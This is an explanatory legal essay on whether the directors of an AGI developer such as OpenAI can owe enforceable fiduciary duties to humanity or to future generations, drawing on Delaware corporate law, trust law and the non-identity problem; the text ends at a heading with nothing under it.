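# Fiduciary duties of an AGI developer's directors to humanity, future generations or member states

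## What a fiduciary duty is and what makes it enforceable

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to be loyal and careful in using power held on behalf of another person or for a set purpose. Trustees and company directors owe such duties. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI claimed an unusually wide duty: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

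No member of the public has a clear right to sue over the Charter's sentence. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, placed the power to enforce it mainly with state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, and partly with shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* called the public the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it also looked to the attorneys general to protect them. A much smaller case helps show whether the sentence describes a legal duty at all.

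### A trustee and five questions

Suppose a woman leaves $500,000 to her brother Tom to manage for her daughter Mia until Mia turns 25. Tom's name is on the account and he decides how to invest the money, but he has to use that power for Mia's benefit. The duty of loyalty forbids him to lend himself the money on easy terms or to buy the family house from the trust at a discount. The duty of care requires him to research an investment before making it. If he breaches either duty, Mia can sue, and a judge can make Tom repay the loss, give up his profit or hand the trust to someone else.

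If the will instead said that Tom holds the money "for the good of humanity", spending it on himself would be just as disloyal. But Mia would no longer be part of the arrangement, and unless the law put someone in her place, no one could take Tom to court for ignoring the will.

Justice Felix Frankfurter of the US Supreme Court wrote in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) that calling someone a fiduciary "only begins" the analysis. A court must go on to ask to whom the person is a fiduciary, what obligations follow, how the person has failed in them, and with what consequences. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, built on Frankfurter's list. J. Travis Laster is a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies incorporated in that state, and he added that whoever sues must be the beneficiary or someone able to sue on the beneficiary's behalf. Five questions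 cover the ground for an AGI developer, an organisation trying to build AGI:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. To whom, or for what purpose?
3. What does it require?
4. Who has standing, the legal right to bring the claim before a court?
5. What can the court order?

Each question has a short answer for Mia's trust, but OpenAI's sentence is clear only about whom the duty serves. The word "our" leaves unclear whether the company or its directors owe the duty.

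### Loyalty and care in a company

Directors, like Tom, control property for somebody else's benefit. In 1921 a Delaware judge called them "stewards, or trustees" for the shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court conceded in *Guth v. Loft* (1939) that directors are technically not trustees, but still treated them as fiduciaries.

The best-known American statement of the duty of loyalty comes from a dispute between business partners. In *Meinhard v. Salmon*, which Latsonas retells, two New York men shared a venture built on a property lease. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a larger and more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court found that Salmon had breached this duty because the opportunity had come to him through the partnership. Judge Benjamin Cardozo described the standard as the "punctilio of an honor the most sensitive" (a punctilio is a strict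 point of conduct).

A director's duty of loyalty also requires good faith, an honest effort to pursue the company's proper aim, and rules out deliberate lawbreaking. According to Laster, a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal to it, even if the shareholders gain. He flatly rejected the argument of some law-and-economics scholars that managers may break a regulation whenever the profit exceeds the penalty. A statute on AI safety would therefore bear on directors both through its own penalties and through their duty of loyalty.

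Care is mostly a matter of preparation. Before they decide, directors must inform themselves of all the material information reasonably available to them.

### Whom the directors of a Delaware company serve

Delaware law matters here because OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are both incorporated there. A Delaware statute puts the board of directors in charge of a corporation's business. Under the default rule, which lawyers often call shareholder primacy, that power comes with a duty to the corporation and its shareholders.

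*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* tested whether directors' duty to shareholders extends to those shareholders' investments in other companies. James McRitchie sued the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. He argued that most of Meta's outside shareholders are institutions that own a slice of nearly every large company, so they depend on the health of the whole economy. If Meta raises its own profit by harming everyone else, he argued, these shareholders lose more on their other holdings than they gain on Meta. McRitchie pointed to press reports of internal analyses linking Instagram use to teenagers' mental health problems. He also contrasted the $5 billion that Meta's board said the company had spent on safety with its $44 billion of share buybacks in 2021. Had he won, directors' duty to diversified investors would have come close to a duty to society.

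Laster assumed that the factual allegations were true and dismissed the case anyway. He held that directors must seek to maximise the corporation's long-term value for its shareholders as "residual claimants", the people who receive whatever is left once the company has paid everyone else. This duty does not cover shareholders' other interests, such as those they have as employees, customers or owners of other companies. He inferred this rule from a line of Delaware Supreme Court decisions. In *Revlon* (1986), for instance, a cosmetics company had given shareholders notes, a form of debt, in exchange for some of their shares. When the company was later put up for sale, the board favoured a bidder who promised to support the price of those notes. The Supreme Court held that this was disloyal, even though many of the noteholders were probably still shareholders.

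The rule leaves directors more room than its critics tend to suppose. They may weigh a decision's effects on workers, users or the public as long as their aim is the company's long-term value. Laster thought they should, since a company that becomes a pariah will not stay valuable. He also agreed with McRitchie that harm to outsiders is a serious problem, but he thought regulation was better suited to it, because if Delaware's legislature tried to regulate such harms through company law, companies that objected could incorporate in another state.

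More important for AGI developers, Laster described the rule as a default that founders can change in the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a corporation. (Lawyers call this document the charter, but OpenAI's Charter is a statement of principles.) He drafted sample clauses that would narrow the company's stated purpose, limit the powers of the company and its directors, or redirect the directors' duties outright. Meta's certificate contained no such clause, so he did not have to decide whether they work, and he wrote only that a clause redirecting the duties "would seem to shift" them. His samples also named diversified investors. Whether a clause could name "humanity" instead is a further question, because that would extend the duties beyond investors.

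### How strictly a court checks

Delaware judges distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what loyalty and care require of a director, from the standard of review, which is how closely a court examines what the director did. The standard of review is often far more lenient. Cook (2026) set out three standards of review in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, a ruling about a student-loan company.

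| Standard of review | When it usually applies | What the judge asks | Carelessness that counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Ordinary decisions by directors with no personal stake | Whether the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith | Gross negligence, which is close to recklessness |
| Enhanced scrutiny | Sales of control and defences against takeovers | Whether the directors' aim, and their way of pursuing it, were reasonable | Conduct outside the range of reasonableness |
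| Entire fairness | Decisions in which the directors have a conflict of interest | Whether the directors can show that the deal was fair | A process that fails the test of fair dealing |

Most of what a board does falls under the business judgment rule. Under this rule, a judge presumes that the directors acted properly and does not ask whether their decision was good. The usual justification is that companies have to take risks, and directors who feared paying for every honest mistake would take too few.

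*Nemec v. Shrader* (2010) shows how much the business judgment rule can cover. A company was about to sell one of its businesses for roughly $700 a share. Just before closing, the board used a contractual right to buy back retired employees' shares at $162.46 each, which left $60 million more for the remaining shareholders. Two retired executives sued and lost. The rule would have protected the opposite choice too. Laster observed that the directors could just as lawfully have let the retirees keep their shares, provided they believed that generous treatment would make the staff work harder and stay longer.

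If an AGI developer were an ordinary corporation, its board could hold back a model it thought dangerous, on the grounds that caution is profitable in the long run. After an informed discussion, the same board could also release the model. A shareholder who challenged either decision would probably lose, absent a conflict of interest or bad faith. Directors who care about humanity therefore have considerable freedom to act on that concern, but nobody can use the default rule to make them do so.

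### Who can sue, and for what

When directors breach their duties, the injured party is usually the company. The board controls the company's claims, and directors seldom choose to sue themselves. A derivative suit lets a shareholder bring the claim on the company's behalf instead, and any money recovered normally goes to the company.

Shareholders can bring derivative suits because they are the residual claimants, and others can gain the right when the residue shrinks. In Laster's example, a company worth $100 owes $40 to secured lenders, $10 to a second layer of lenders and $20 to unsecured creditors, which leaves a residue of $30 for shareholders. If the company's value falls to $60, the first two groups still receive their $50, but only $10 remains for the unsecured creditors. These creditors are now residual claimants too, and because the company is insolvent, Delaware law lets creditors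 bring derivative suits.

Even then, the directors owe the creditors no fiduciary duty, and the creditors can only sue on the company's behalf. The Delaware Supreme Court settled this in *Gheewalla* (2007), and Laster applied the same principle to customers, suppliers and employees with contracts. The law can therefore let a person sue over a duty that directors owe to someone else. In theory this is encouraging for a duty to humanity, because the beneficiary would not have to be the one who sues. But a member of the public who is neither a shareholder nor a creditor has no residual claim on the company, and so cannot bring a derivative suit.

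A successful plaintiff may still collect nothing from the directors personally. Many companies include an exculpation clause in the certificate of incorporation, which spares directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, and a court can still make other orders, such as an injunction to stop a transaction. In *Drakes Landing*, the plaintiffs conceded that the directors had no conflict of interest, so, as Cook explained, they would have had to plead facts suggesting bad faith to win damages despite the company's exculpation clause.

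Meta's directors invoked such a clause against McRitchie, and Laster rejected that defence. If the law had required the directors to serve diversified investors, they might have acted in bad faith by deliberately pursuing a different goal, and the clause would not have protected them. The same reasoning should apply to a certificate that validly committed directors to humanity's interests. Directors who knowingly put profit first could lose the clause's protection, though this would matter only if someone had standing to sue.

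### The legal forms, and which ones OpenAI and Anthropic use

The answers to the five questions vary with the kind of organisation. Five kinds matter for AGI developers:

- An ordinary corporation is a for-profit company whose directors pursue its long-term value for the shareholders.
- A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' money, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate.
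- A nonprofit corporation is a company that pursues its stated purpose and has no owners entitled to its profits.
- A charitable trust is property that trustees must use for a purpose the law accepts as benefiting the public.
- A purpose trust is property that trustees must use for a stated purpose instead of for named people; an enforcer, a person with the right to hold them to it, often stands in for the missing beneficiary.

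As of December 2026 OpenAI combines two of these forms. Its nonprofit corporation, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a PBC called OpenAI Group, which runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the arrangement took effect in October 2025. Its stake and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). At first, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, and OpenAI planned to have a second director leave the Group's board within a year. A person who sits on both boards serves a charitable purpose as a Foundation director but has to balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests as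 a Group director.

Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent, is a Delaware PBC and registered its shares as one in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The five trustees of a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the share that gives them their votes, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

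## Whether directors can owe a duty to humanity as a whole

Many company lawyers would object to OpenAI's sentence before asking who could sue over it. They doubt that anyone can owe a fiduciary duty to humanity at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. Loyalty needs an identifiable beneficiary, because nobody can put a person's interests first without knowing who the person is.
2. Humanity consists of about eight billion people whose interests conflict.
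3. No accepted measure ranks those interests against each other.
4. A duty to humanity therefore has no content, and directors who owe it answer to nobody.

Most of this argument comes from a ninety-year debate about whether directors should serve workers, customers and local communities as well as shareholders. If the objections to that more modest idea are right, they should also rule out a duty to everyone alive.

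### The case against

The debate began when the Harvard law professor E. Merrick Dodd asked whether managers had to work for shareholders alone. In *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, Dodd (1932) argued that managers are fiduciaries for the company as an institution, which has a social role besides making money. He quoted Owen D. Young, an executive at General Electric, who saw himself as a trustee for some fifty thousand shareholders, nearly a hundred thousand workers, and the customers and general public. Dodd conceded that serving classes with conflicting interests might be "an impossible task" and might give managers "dangerous powers". He claimed only that company law did not forbid them to try.

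Adolf Berle, the law professor whom Dodd was criticising, replied within the year (Berle 1932). He accepted Dodd's economics but objected on grounds of accountability. He wrote that lawyers should keep the duty to shareholders until they could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". Otherwise, he argued, society would be giving managers practically absolute power "with a pious wish that something nice will come out of it all". Berle hoped that companies would one day answer to workers, customers and the community, and an enforceable scheme of responsibilities would meet his objection.

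Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that a manager with two masters can excuse neglecting either by pointing to the other, and so answers to neither. They also thought the second master unnecessary. In a passage that Kovvali (2023) quotes, they wrote that maximising profit helps other groups "automatically", and that society should deal with the remaining problems by changing the prices companies face, for example by taxing pollution. This answer is weakest for very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $1 trillion that risks $100 trillion of damage would bear at most 1% of the loss. Regulators could still step in beforehand, but the threat of paying afterwards would not be enough to deter the developer.

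In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) found that thirty-two American states had constituency statutes, which let directors consider groups other than shareholders. Nearly all of these statutes name employees and customers, thirteen name society, and two name the environment. Fourteen also let directors consider anything else they think relevant, which suggests that legislators were unsure what the list should include.

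Bebchuk and Tallarita then asked how a conscientious director would use such a list. If a company moves a factory, its directors would have to decide whether to count the gains of the town that receives it, whether it matters if that town is abroad, and whether to count a competitor's workers, who may lose their jobs. They would then have to decide whether to maximise the total benefit or to care about how it is spread. Supporters of wider duties mostly leave these questions to the directors.

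Bebchuk and Tallarita thought the difficulty showed that the effect of wider duties depends entirely on directors' discretion, but they did not treat it as a reason to reject those duties. They expected directors to favour shareholders because they have incentives to do so. In a related study with Kobi Kastiel, they found no difference between the choices of directors whom the law allowed to consider other groups and those of directors whom it required to do so. This is good evidence against relying on a duty that nobody can enforce, but weaker evidence against an enforceable one, because supporters of wider duties have generally not wanted to let the other groups sue.

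### A purpose in place of a person

The idea in English trust law that loyalty needs an identifiable beneficiary goes back at least to *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). Ann Cracherode had left the remainder of her estate to the bishop to spend on "objects of benevolence and liberality" of his choosing, and her relatives challenged the gift. The bishop did not want the money for himself, but the judge, Sir William Grant, held that the trust failed. "There must be somebody," he wrote, "in whose favour the court can decree performance." Lord Eldon upheld the decision the next year, and the money went to the relatives.

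Lawyers call Grant's rule the beneficiary principle. Without it, the bishop would in practice have owned the money, because nobody was entitled to demand anything from him and "liberality" was too vague for a court to tell a proper gift from an improper one.

A private trust for all eight billion people would presumably be void because it would have too many beneficiaries. In the mid-1980s, the West Yorkshire county council tried to set up a trust for any or all of the county's inhabitants, who numbered about 2.5 million. An English court held the trust void because trustees could not sensibly administer a trust for so large a class.

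Charity law avoids the difficulty by requiring a public purpose instead of a class of beneficiaries. A trust to relieve hunger is valid even though no hungry person owns a share of it. The court asks whether the law recognises the purpose as benefiting the public, as it does with relieving poverty or advancing education. It can then compare the trustees' spending with that purpose, and the attorney general can usually sue in place of a beneficiary.

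*Morice* shows one limit of the exception. Cracherode's trust failed partly because "benevolence and liberality" covered more than charity does. A strict court could raise the same objection to a will that left money simply "for the good of humanity", like the one in Tom's case. OpenAI's nonprofit has a narrower purpose. According to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), the open letter against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, the nonprofit's founding document commits it to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". That is still very broad, but it concerns one technology, and the same document rules out private gain.

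Paul Miller and Andrew Gold argue in *Fiduciary Governance* (2015) that charities are not an anomaly in fiduciary law, because the usual picture of a fiduciary as someone who manages the affairs of particular people covers only part of that law. Other fiduciaries have what Miller and Gold call a governance mandate, the task of pursuing an abstract purpose. They discuss charitable trusts, public purpose corporations and conventional business corporations under this heading. Loyalty then means using the power only for the stated purpose, so a director can be loyal in this sense without knowing the name of anyone who benefits.

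On this view, "humanity" in OpenAI's sentence is best read as shorthand for a purpose. But OpenAI's leaders have often spoken of humanity as if it were a person. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". A beneficiary such as Mia can demand information and go to court. Treating humanity as a purpose makes the duty legally possible, but it takes away any rights that individual people might have had as beneficiaries.

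It also does not resolve Latsonas's doubt that a duty of such breadth could "constrain, discipline, or bind at all". A purpose may be valid and still be so broad that almost any decision is consistent with it.

### Beneficiaries whose interests conflict

Trustees often face conflicts between beneficiaries. Suppose Tom is the trustee of a trust that pays income to Mia's grandmother for life and gives Mia the capital when her grandmother dies. Shares that pay high dividends suit the grandmother, while shares that grow in value suit Mia. The law requires Tom to be impartial, which means he must consider each of them fairly but need not give them equal results.

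Trustees can even favour one group openly without breaching their duty of impartiality. In *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman*, a 1999 English Court of Appeal case, the trustees of a pension scheme used a surplus to cut contributions and improve benefits for members who were still working, and gave existing pensioners nothing extra. The pensioners complained, and the Pensions Ombudsman agreed with them. The courts sided with the trustees, holding that they could prefer some members to others as long as they used their power for its proper purpose and considered what was relevant.

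Colin Mayer, a professor of management at Oxford, made a similar point about companies in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism*, his reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita. He argued that boards face trade-offs even when they serve only shareholders, and that judging these trade-offs is a basic part of their work. For example, a shareholder who plans to sell next month may want something different from one who plans to hold for thirty years.

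Neither reply fully solves the problem for a duty to humanity. Tom has a will that sets out who gets income and who gets capital. Company directors can use money as a common measure, and they can work out whose money comes last from Delaware's rule about residual claimants. Directors who owed a duty to humanity would have neither a will nor a common measure. The trust cases show that conflicting interests don't make loyalty impossible, but they don't give directors a way to weigh a cure for patients in one country against lost jobs in another.

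### States as trustees for everyone

Some international lawyers have argued that fiduciaries can owe duties to humanity, but the fiduciaries they have in mind are states. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that a state can claim authority over people who cannot easily escape its power only if it uses that power on their behalf. A state acts mainly for its own population, but international law also gives it responsibilities towards humanity as a whole, for example when refugees reach its border.

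Much of their theory consists of prohibitions. A government that enslaves a minority cannot claim to be acting on the minority's behalf, however much the majority gains. A court could identify this breach without adding up the interests of the whole population.

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), Eyal Benvenisti compared a modern country to a small flat in a crowded building, where one family's choices constantly affect the neighbours. He argued that governments should listen to the foreigners their decisions affect, take their interests into account and explain the result. In his view, governments may still put their own citizens first, but they should spare outsiders harm when they can do so without any loss to those citizens.

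Seth Davis rejected the comparison between public officials and private fiduciaries in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014). He argued that private fiduciary law works because the fiduciary serves a fairly definite group with a fairly definite aim. A trustee investing for a family, for example, can look for a good return at an acceptable risk. Officials serve a public that disagrees about its own interests, under laws that pursue several goals at once. If judges tried to enforce loyalty to such a public, they would either defer to officials so heavily that the duty meant little, or start choosing between policies themselves.

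Davis's objection is strong against a duty to do whatever is best for the public, but weaker against prohibitions. A judge doesn't need a theory of the common good to see that an official who takes bribes for permits is disloyal.

Even if the theory is right about states, it applies only partly to companies. An AGI developer may be able to expose people in every country to risks they never accepted and cannot avoid by refusing to use its products. That resembles the power Criddle and Fox-Decent start from, but the developer does not claim the right to make laws for those people. Chemical plants also impose risks on their neighbours, and the law deals with those risks through regulation and liability, without making a plant's directors trustees for the whole town.

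A voluntary promise is a better reason to treat OpenAI differently. In private law, people often become fiduciaries by agreeing to act for somebody else, and OpenAI publicly took on a duty that most companies never mention. But unlike a state, a for-profit developer has shareholders to whom its directors already owe duties, and a statement of principles does not obviously displace those duties. The theories of Criddle, Fox-Decent and Benvenisti therefore give founders and legislators a reason to create a duty to humanity, but they do not show that company law already contains one.

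A duty to humanity also raises a problem of legitimacy, because citizens of a democracy can vote out their government, but humanity did not choose OpenAI's board. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". A board that decided on its own what humanity needs would be hard to reconcile with that principle. Benvenisti's milder duties to listen, to explain and to avoid needless harm seem better suited to a company.

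### A release with a 1% chance of catastrophe

An example shows how much a duty to humanity can settle without a complete ranking of interests. Suppose releasing a new AI model now would speed up medical research and, if all goes well, save 2 million lives. The developer's safety team estimates a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people and cancel the benefits.

The board has three alternatives to an immediate release. It could add a monitoring system that halves the risk and costs the company $300 million, with no loss to users. It could wait a year, which would cut the risk further but save fewer lives. Or it could abandon the model.

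| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Lives saved if all goes well | Expected net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1% | 2 million | 0.98 million |
| Release now with monitoring | 0.5% | 2 million | 1.49 million |
| Release after a year | 0.1% | 1.4 million | 1.30 million |
| Never release | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last column weights each outcome by its probability. For an immediate release, that means 99% of 2 million lives saved, minus 1% of 100 million deaths.

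The duty rules out releasing now without monitoring. Monitoring keeps all the benefits and halves the risk, and its only drawback is that it would cost the company $300 million. A director who had to serve humanity could not prefer the company's money to an expected half a million lives, whichever theory of welfare she held. She might have an argument if the company would otherwise spend the $300 million on saving more people. The duty would also rule out voting without reading the safety team's findings, or hurrying the release to raise the value of the directors' own shares.

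The other three options remain open. A board that maximises expected lives would release the model with monitoring. A board that gives extra weight to disasters might wait, which would save about 190,000 fewer lives in expectation but carry a fifth of the risk. A third board might think it wrong to risk the lives of 100 million people who never agreed to it, and abandon the model. Philosophers have long disagreed about these positions, and a judge has no obvious legal basis for choosing between them.

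The directors' choice depends on the estimates as much as on the ethics. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, even the delayed release carries 8 million expected deaths, against 1.4 million lives saved. Never releasing the model is then the best option by expected lives as well. Engineers may have little evidence for choosing between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk, so the duty of care would probably require more of directors than the duty of loyalty. They would have to commission tests, hear from people who disagree and find out how the safety team reached its numbers.

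A company can narrow the remaining choice by stating in advance how it will treat uncertainty. Altman's *Our principles* calls for "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and for relaxing limits as evidence accumulates. Under that rule, waiting a year looks better than releasing immediately with monitoring. Another approach is to regulate how the board decides. Teubner (1985) proposed turning directors' broad social responsibilities into procedural duties to disclose, audit, justify and consult. It is much easier for judges to check whether a board consulted anyone than whether it served humanity.

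OpenAI faced a decision of this general kind in August 2026, when it paused some model work after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough to continue. The two decisions do not contradict each other, because each company was judging its own models. But even with identical evidence, two loyal boards could disagree about whether to pause.

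### To whom the directors would answer

Even where the duty is clear, there may be nobody who can sue to enforce it, as with Tom's will. In 2017 Altman said of OpenAI, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole," but humanity as a whole cannot call a meeting, dismiss a director or hire a lawyer.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, apply Berle's worry to AI companies. They study people whom a company empowers to override its investors for the sake of a mission, and call them "agents without principals". Because benefiting society is an open-ended goal, the company cannot design rewards that reliably make these people pursue it. Critics usually fear that such guardians will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter add that the guardians may also do too much and damage both the investors and the mission.

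Fried and Reiter use "accountability to investors" to mean that investors can replace the guardians. A charity's directors have no shareholders who can remove them, but they may be accountable in a different way, to an attorney general who can sue. This is closer to the enforceable scheme Berle demanded than the OpenAI Charter alone, which names no enforcer and provides no remedy.

### The promise to stop competing

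The Charter also contains a more specific promise, which tests the duty where the company's interests conflict with the mission. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a race to AGI that left too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

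Suppose a careful rival has reached that point. If OpenAI keeps racing, both companies will cut their testing short, and the chance that AGI kills everyone is 4%. If OpenAI stops and helps the rival, the chance falls to 2%, but OpenAI loses four-fifths of its value. The expected value of $100 of OpenAI shares is therefore $96 if it races and $19.60 if it stops, but stopping saves an expected 160 million lives.

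The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation would struggle to justify stopping. A catastrophe would also destroy the value of the shares, but the arithmetic already includes that loss. On Laster's reasoning in the Meta case, the shareholders' other interests, presumably including staying alive, would not change the conclusion. The directors could try to negotiate payment or a stake in the rival, but without some such compensation they would be giving away most of the company's value.

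For directors whose only duty is to OpenAI's mission, the same facts favour stopping. Under the Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

Even so, directors could honestly decide against stopping for many reasons. They would have to judge whether the rival was careful enough, whether its values were sound and how close it was to AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and combining the efforts of two leading developers might do that. An agreement between competitors to stop competing could also break antitrust law. A court could find disloyalty if the directors refused to consider the question, or if their emails showed that they thought the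 rival qualified but carried on to protect the share price. It would have much more trouble finding disloyalty if the directors sincerely thought the rival was reckless.

The stop-and-assist promise once had some contractual support. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees had to sign agreements putting the arm's obligation to the Charter first, even if this cost them their whole financial stake. In April 2025, *Not for Private Gain* listed the promise among the safeguards whose future was unknown under the restructuring OpenAI then proposed.

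OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). In August 2026 the version on its website still contained both the sentence about fiduciary duty and the promise to stop and assist. Altman's *Our principles*, from April 2026, contains neither. He kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not promise to stop competing. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the Charter or say whether the older promise still applies.

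OpenAI has more recently proposed that its competitors slow down too. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI labs to agree on those limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. A shared limit would be a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than the Charter's promise, because its rivals would have to observe it too.

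## Whether directors can owe a duty to future generations

Most of the people AGI could affect have not been born, but the law already recognizes duties to people who do not exist yet. For centuries, families have left property in trust for unborn grandchildren, and courts enforce the trustees' duties to them. The difficulty is extending this arrangement from one family to everyone who will ever live.

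### Unborn children in a family trust

Suppose the will gives Mia the income from the $500,000 for life and divides the capital among her children when she dies. Mia is twelve and has no children, but Tom already owes duties to any she may have. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, anyone with a future interest in a trust is a beneficiary. The duty of impartiality, which earlier applied between Mia and her grandmother, therefore also protects Mia's future children.

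This limits how Tom can invest. If he put everything into bonds paying 6%, Mia would receive $30,000 a year, but the capital would never grow. After fifty years of 2% inflation, it would buy only what about $186,000 buys now. If he chose shares that pay no dividends, Mia's children might inherit a large sum while she received nothing. Tom has to avoid both extremes, and a child born in 2045 could in principle sue over investments he made in 2026.

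Until then, somebody else has to speak for the child. A parent can usually do so. Delaware's version of this rule, reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, requires that parent and child have no material conflict of interest. A relative with substantially the same interest as the child can also do so. Maine's *Representation by person having substantially identical interest* adopts the Code's wording on this, and again requires that the two people's interests do not conflict. If Mia already had a daughter, the girl's representative could speak for later siblings about investments, because all the children would want the capital to grow. But the daughter would gain from closing the trust early and taking all the money, so her representative could not speak for her siblings on that question.

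The Maine Legislature's *PUBLIC Law Chapter 618* lets a judge appoint a representative if nobody suitable is available. Lawyers traditionally call a person appointed to speak for someone in a single lawsuit a guardian ad litem. The Code lets an appointed representative consider benefits to living family members, so she might accept a slightly smaller share for an unborn child to end a feud.

### From one family to everyone

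These rules work for Mia's children because the will fixes their shares and they mostly want the same thing from Tom. Tom or a living relative has also usually started a lawsuit before a judge looks for a representative.

People who will live in 2100 and 2400 have no fund to divide and no document that sets out their shares. Their interests may also conflict, for example if people in 2100 could use up something that people in 2400 will need. The conflict-of-interest rule causes even more trouble, because if an AGI developer has to choose between benefiting its present users and protecting later people from a risk, every user has a stake on one side. A guardian might be more neutral, but no general rule of company law requires a judge to appoint one for all future people.

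Directors could still serve a purpose that includes benefiting future generations, just as a charity serves a purpose rather than named people. That purpose could outlast everyone who wrote it, so it matters how long the law says such an arrangement can continue.

### How long a trust can last

English and American judges worried that the dead would control property forever, so they developed the rule against perpetuities. The traditional rule voids an interest in a trust unless it is certain to vest (become somebody's settled right) or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. A gift to "whichever of Mia's descendants are alive in 2200" would break the rule, because everyone alive today will probably have died well over 21 years before then.

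Delaware has largely abandoned this limit. In the 1990s the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 5, of Title 25* abolished it for personal property held in trust, meaning property other than land and buildings. The current Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations* keeps a 110-year limit for land, with exceptions for charitable and some other trusts. It counts company shares as personal property even if the company owns land. It removes the limits on how long a non-charitable purpose trust may last, so a Delaware trust could indefinitely hold shares in an AGI developer for a stated purpose. A Delaware corporation itself has no end date unless its certificate sets one.

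Time limits therefore don't prevent a duty from covering the distant future. The old worry about the dead controlling the living still has some force, because founders writing a purpose in 2026 know very little about what people in 2200 will want. That is a good reason to protect those people's choices instead of choosing for them.

### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a stranger difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large changes in society affect whom people meet and when they have children. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. AGI would probably change daily life at least as much as those inventions did.

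Suppose that people born after 2150 will live to 100 on average if a developer is careful, but only to 70 if it is hasty. If it is hasty, hardly any of those people would have existed had it been careful. Their lives are worth living, and their only alternative was never to exist. The hasty choice therefore seems to leave none of them worse off, yet it is hard to believe that it was just as good. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He thought such a choice could be worse even though it was worse for nobody, but he never found a complete theory to explain why.

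The non-identity problem undermines any duty that a person breaches only by leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Compensation usually depends on the same comparison. Judges have faced a version of the problem in "wrongful life" cases, where a disabled child sues a doctor whose negligence kept the parents from avoiding the pregnancy. Most American courts have rejected these claims, partly because they see no way to compare a disabled life with no life at all. Someone suing an AGI developer in 2150 could face the same objection.

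Mia's children are in a better position, because Tom's duty concerns a fund. If he invests badly, a court can make him restore the fund to the value it should have had. Even if his losses affected when Mia had children, and therefore which children she had, those children are entitled to the restored fund.

A duty to a purpose avoids the problem in a similar way. Directors who must promote the welfare of later people, whoever they turn out to be, can see that lives of 100 years serve that purpose better than lives of 70. They do not have to identify anyone whom the hasty choice harms. The purpose also covers human extinction, which a duty owed to future individuals handles badly because, if everyone died, no later person would exist whose rights the directors had violated.

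Some philosophers think we can also owe duties to individual future people, because knowingly creating conditions that will violate someone's rights can wrong them even if they are glad to be alive. This argument is more plausible for poisoning or enslavement than for a gradual loss of prosperity. Defining the duty by a purpose also leaves a gap, because "the benefit of future generations" doesn't settle whether ten billion very happy people would be better than twenty billion slightly less happy ones.

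### Children who sued for later generations

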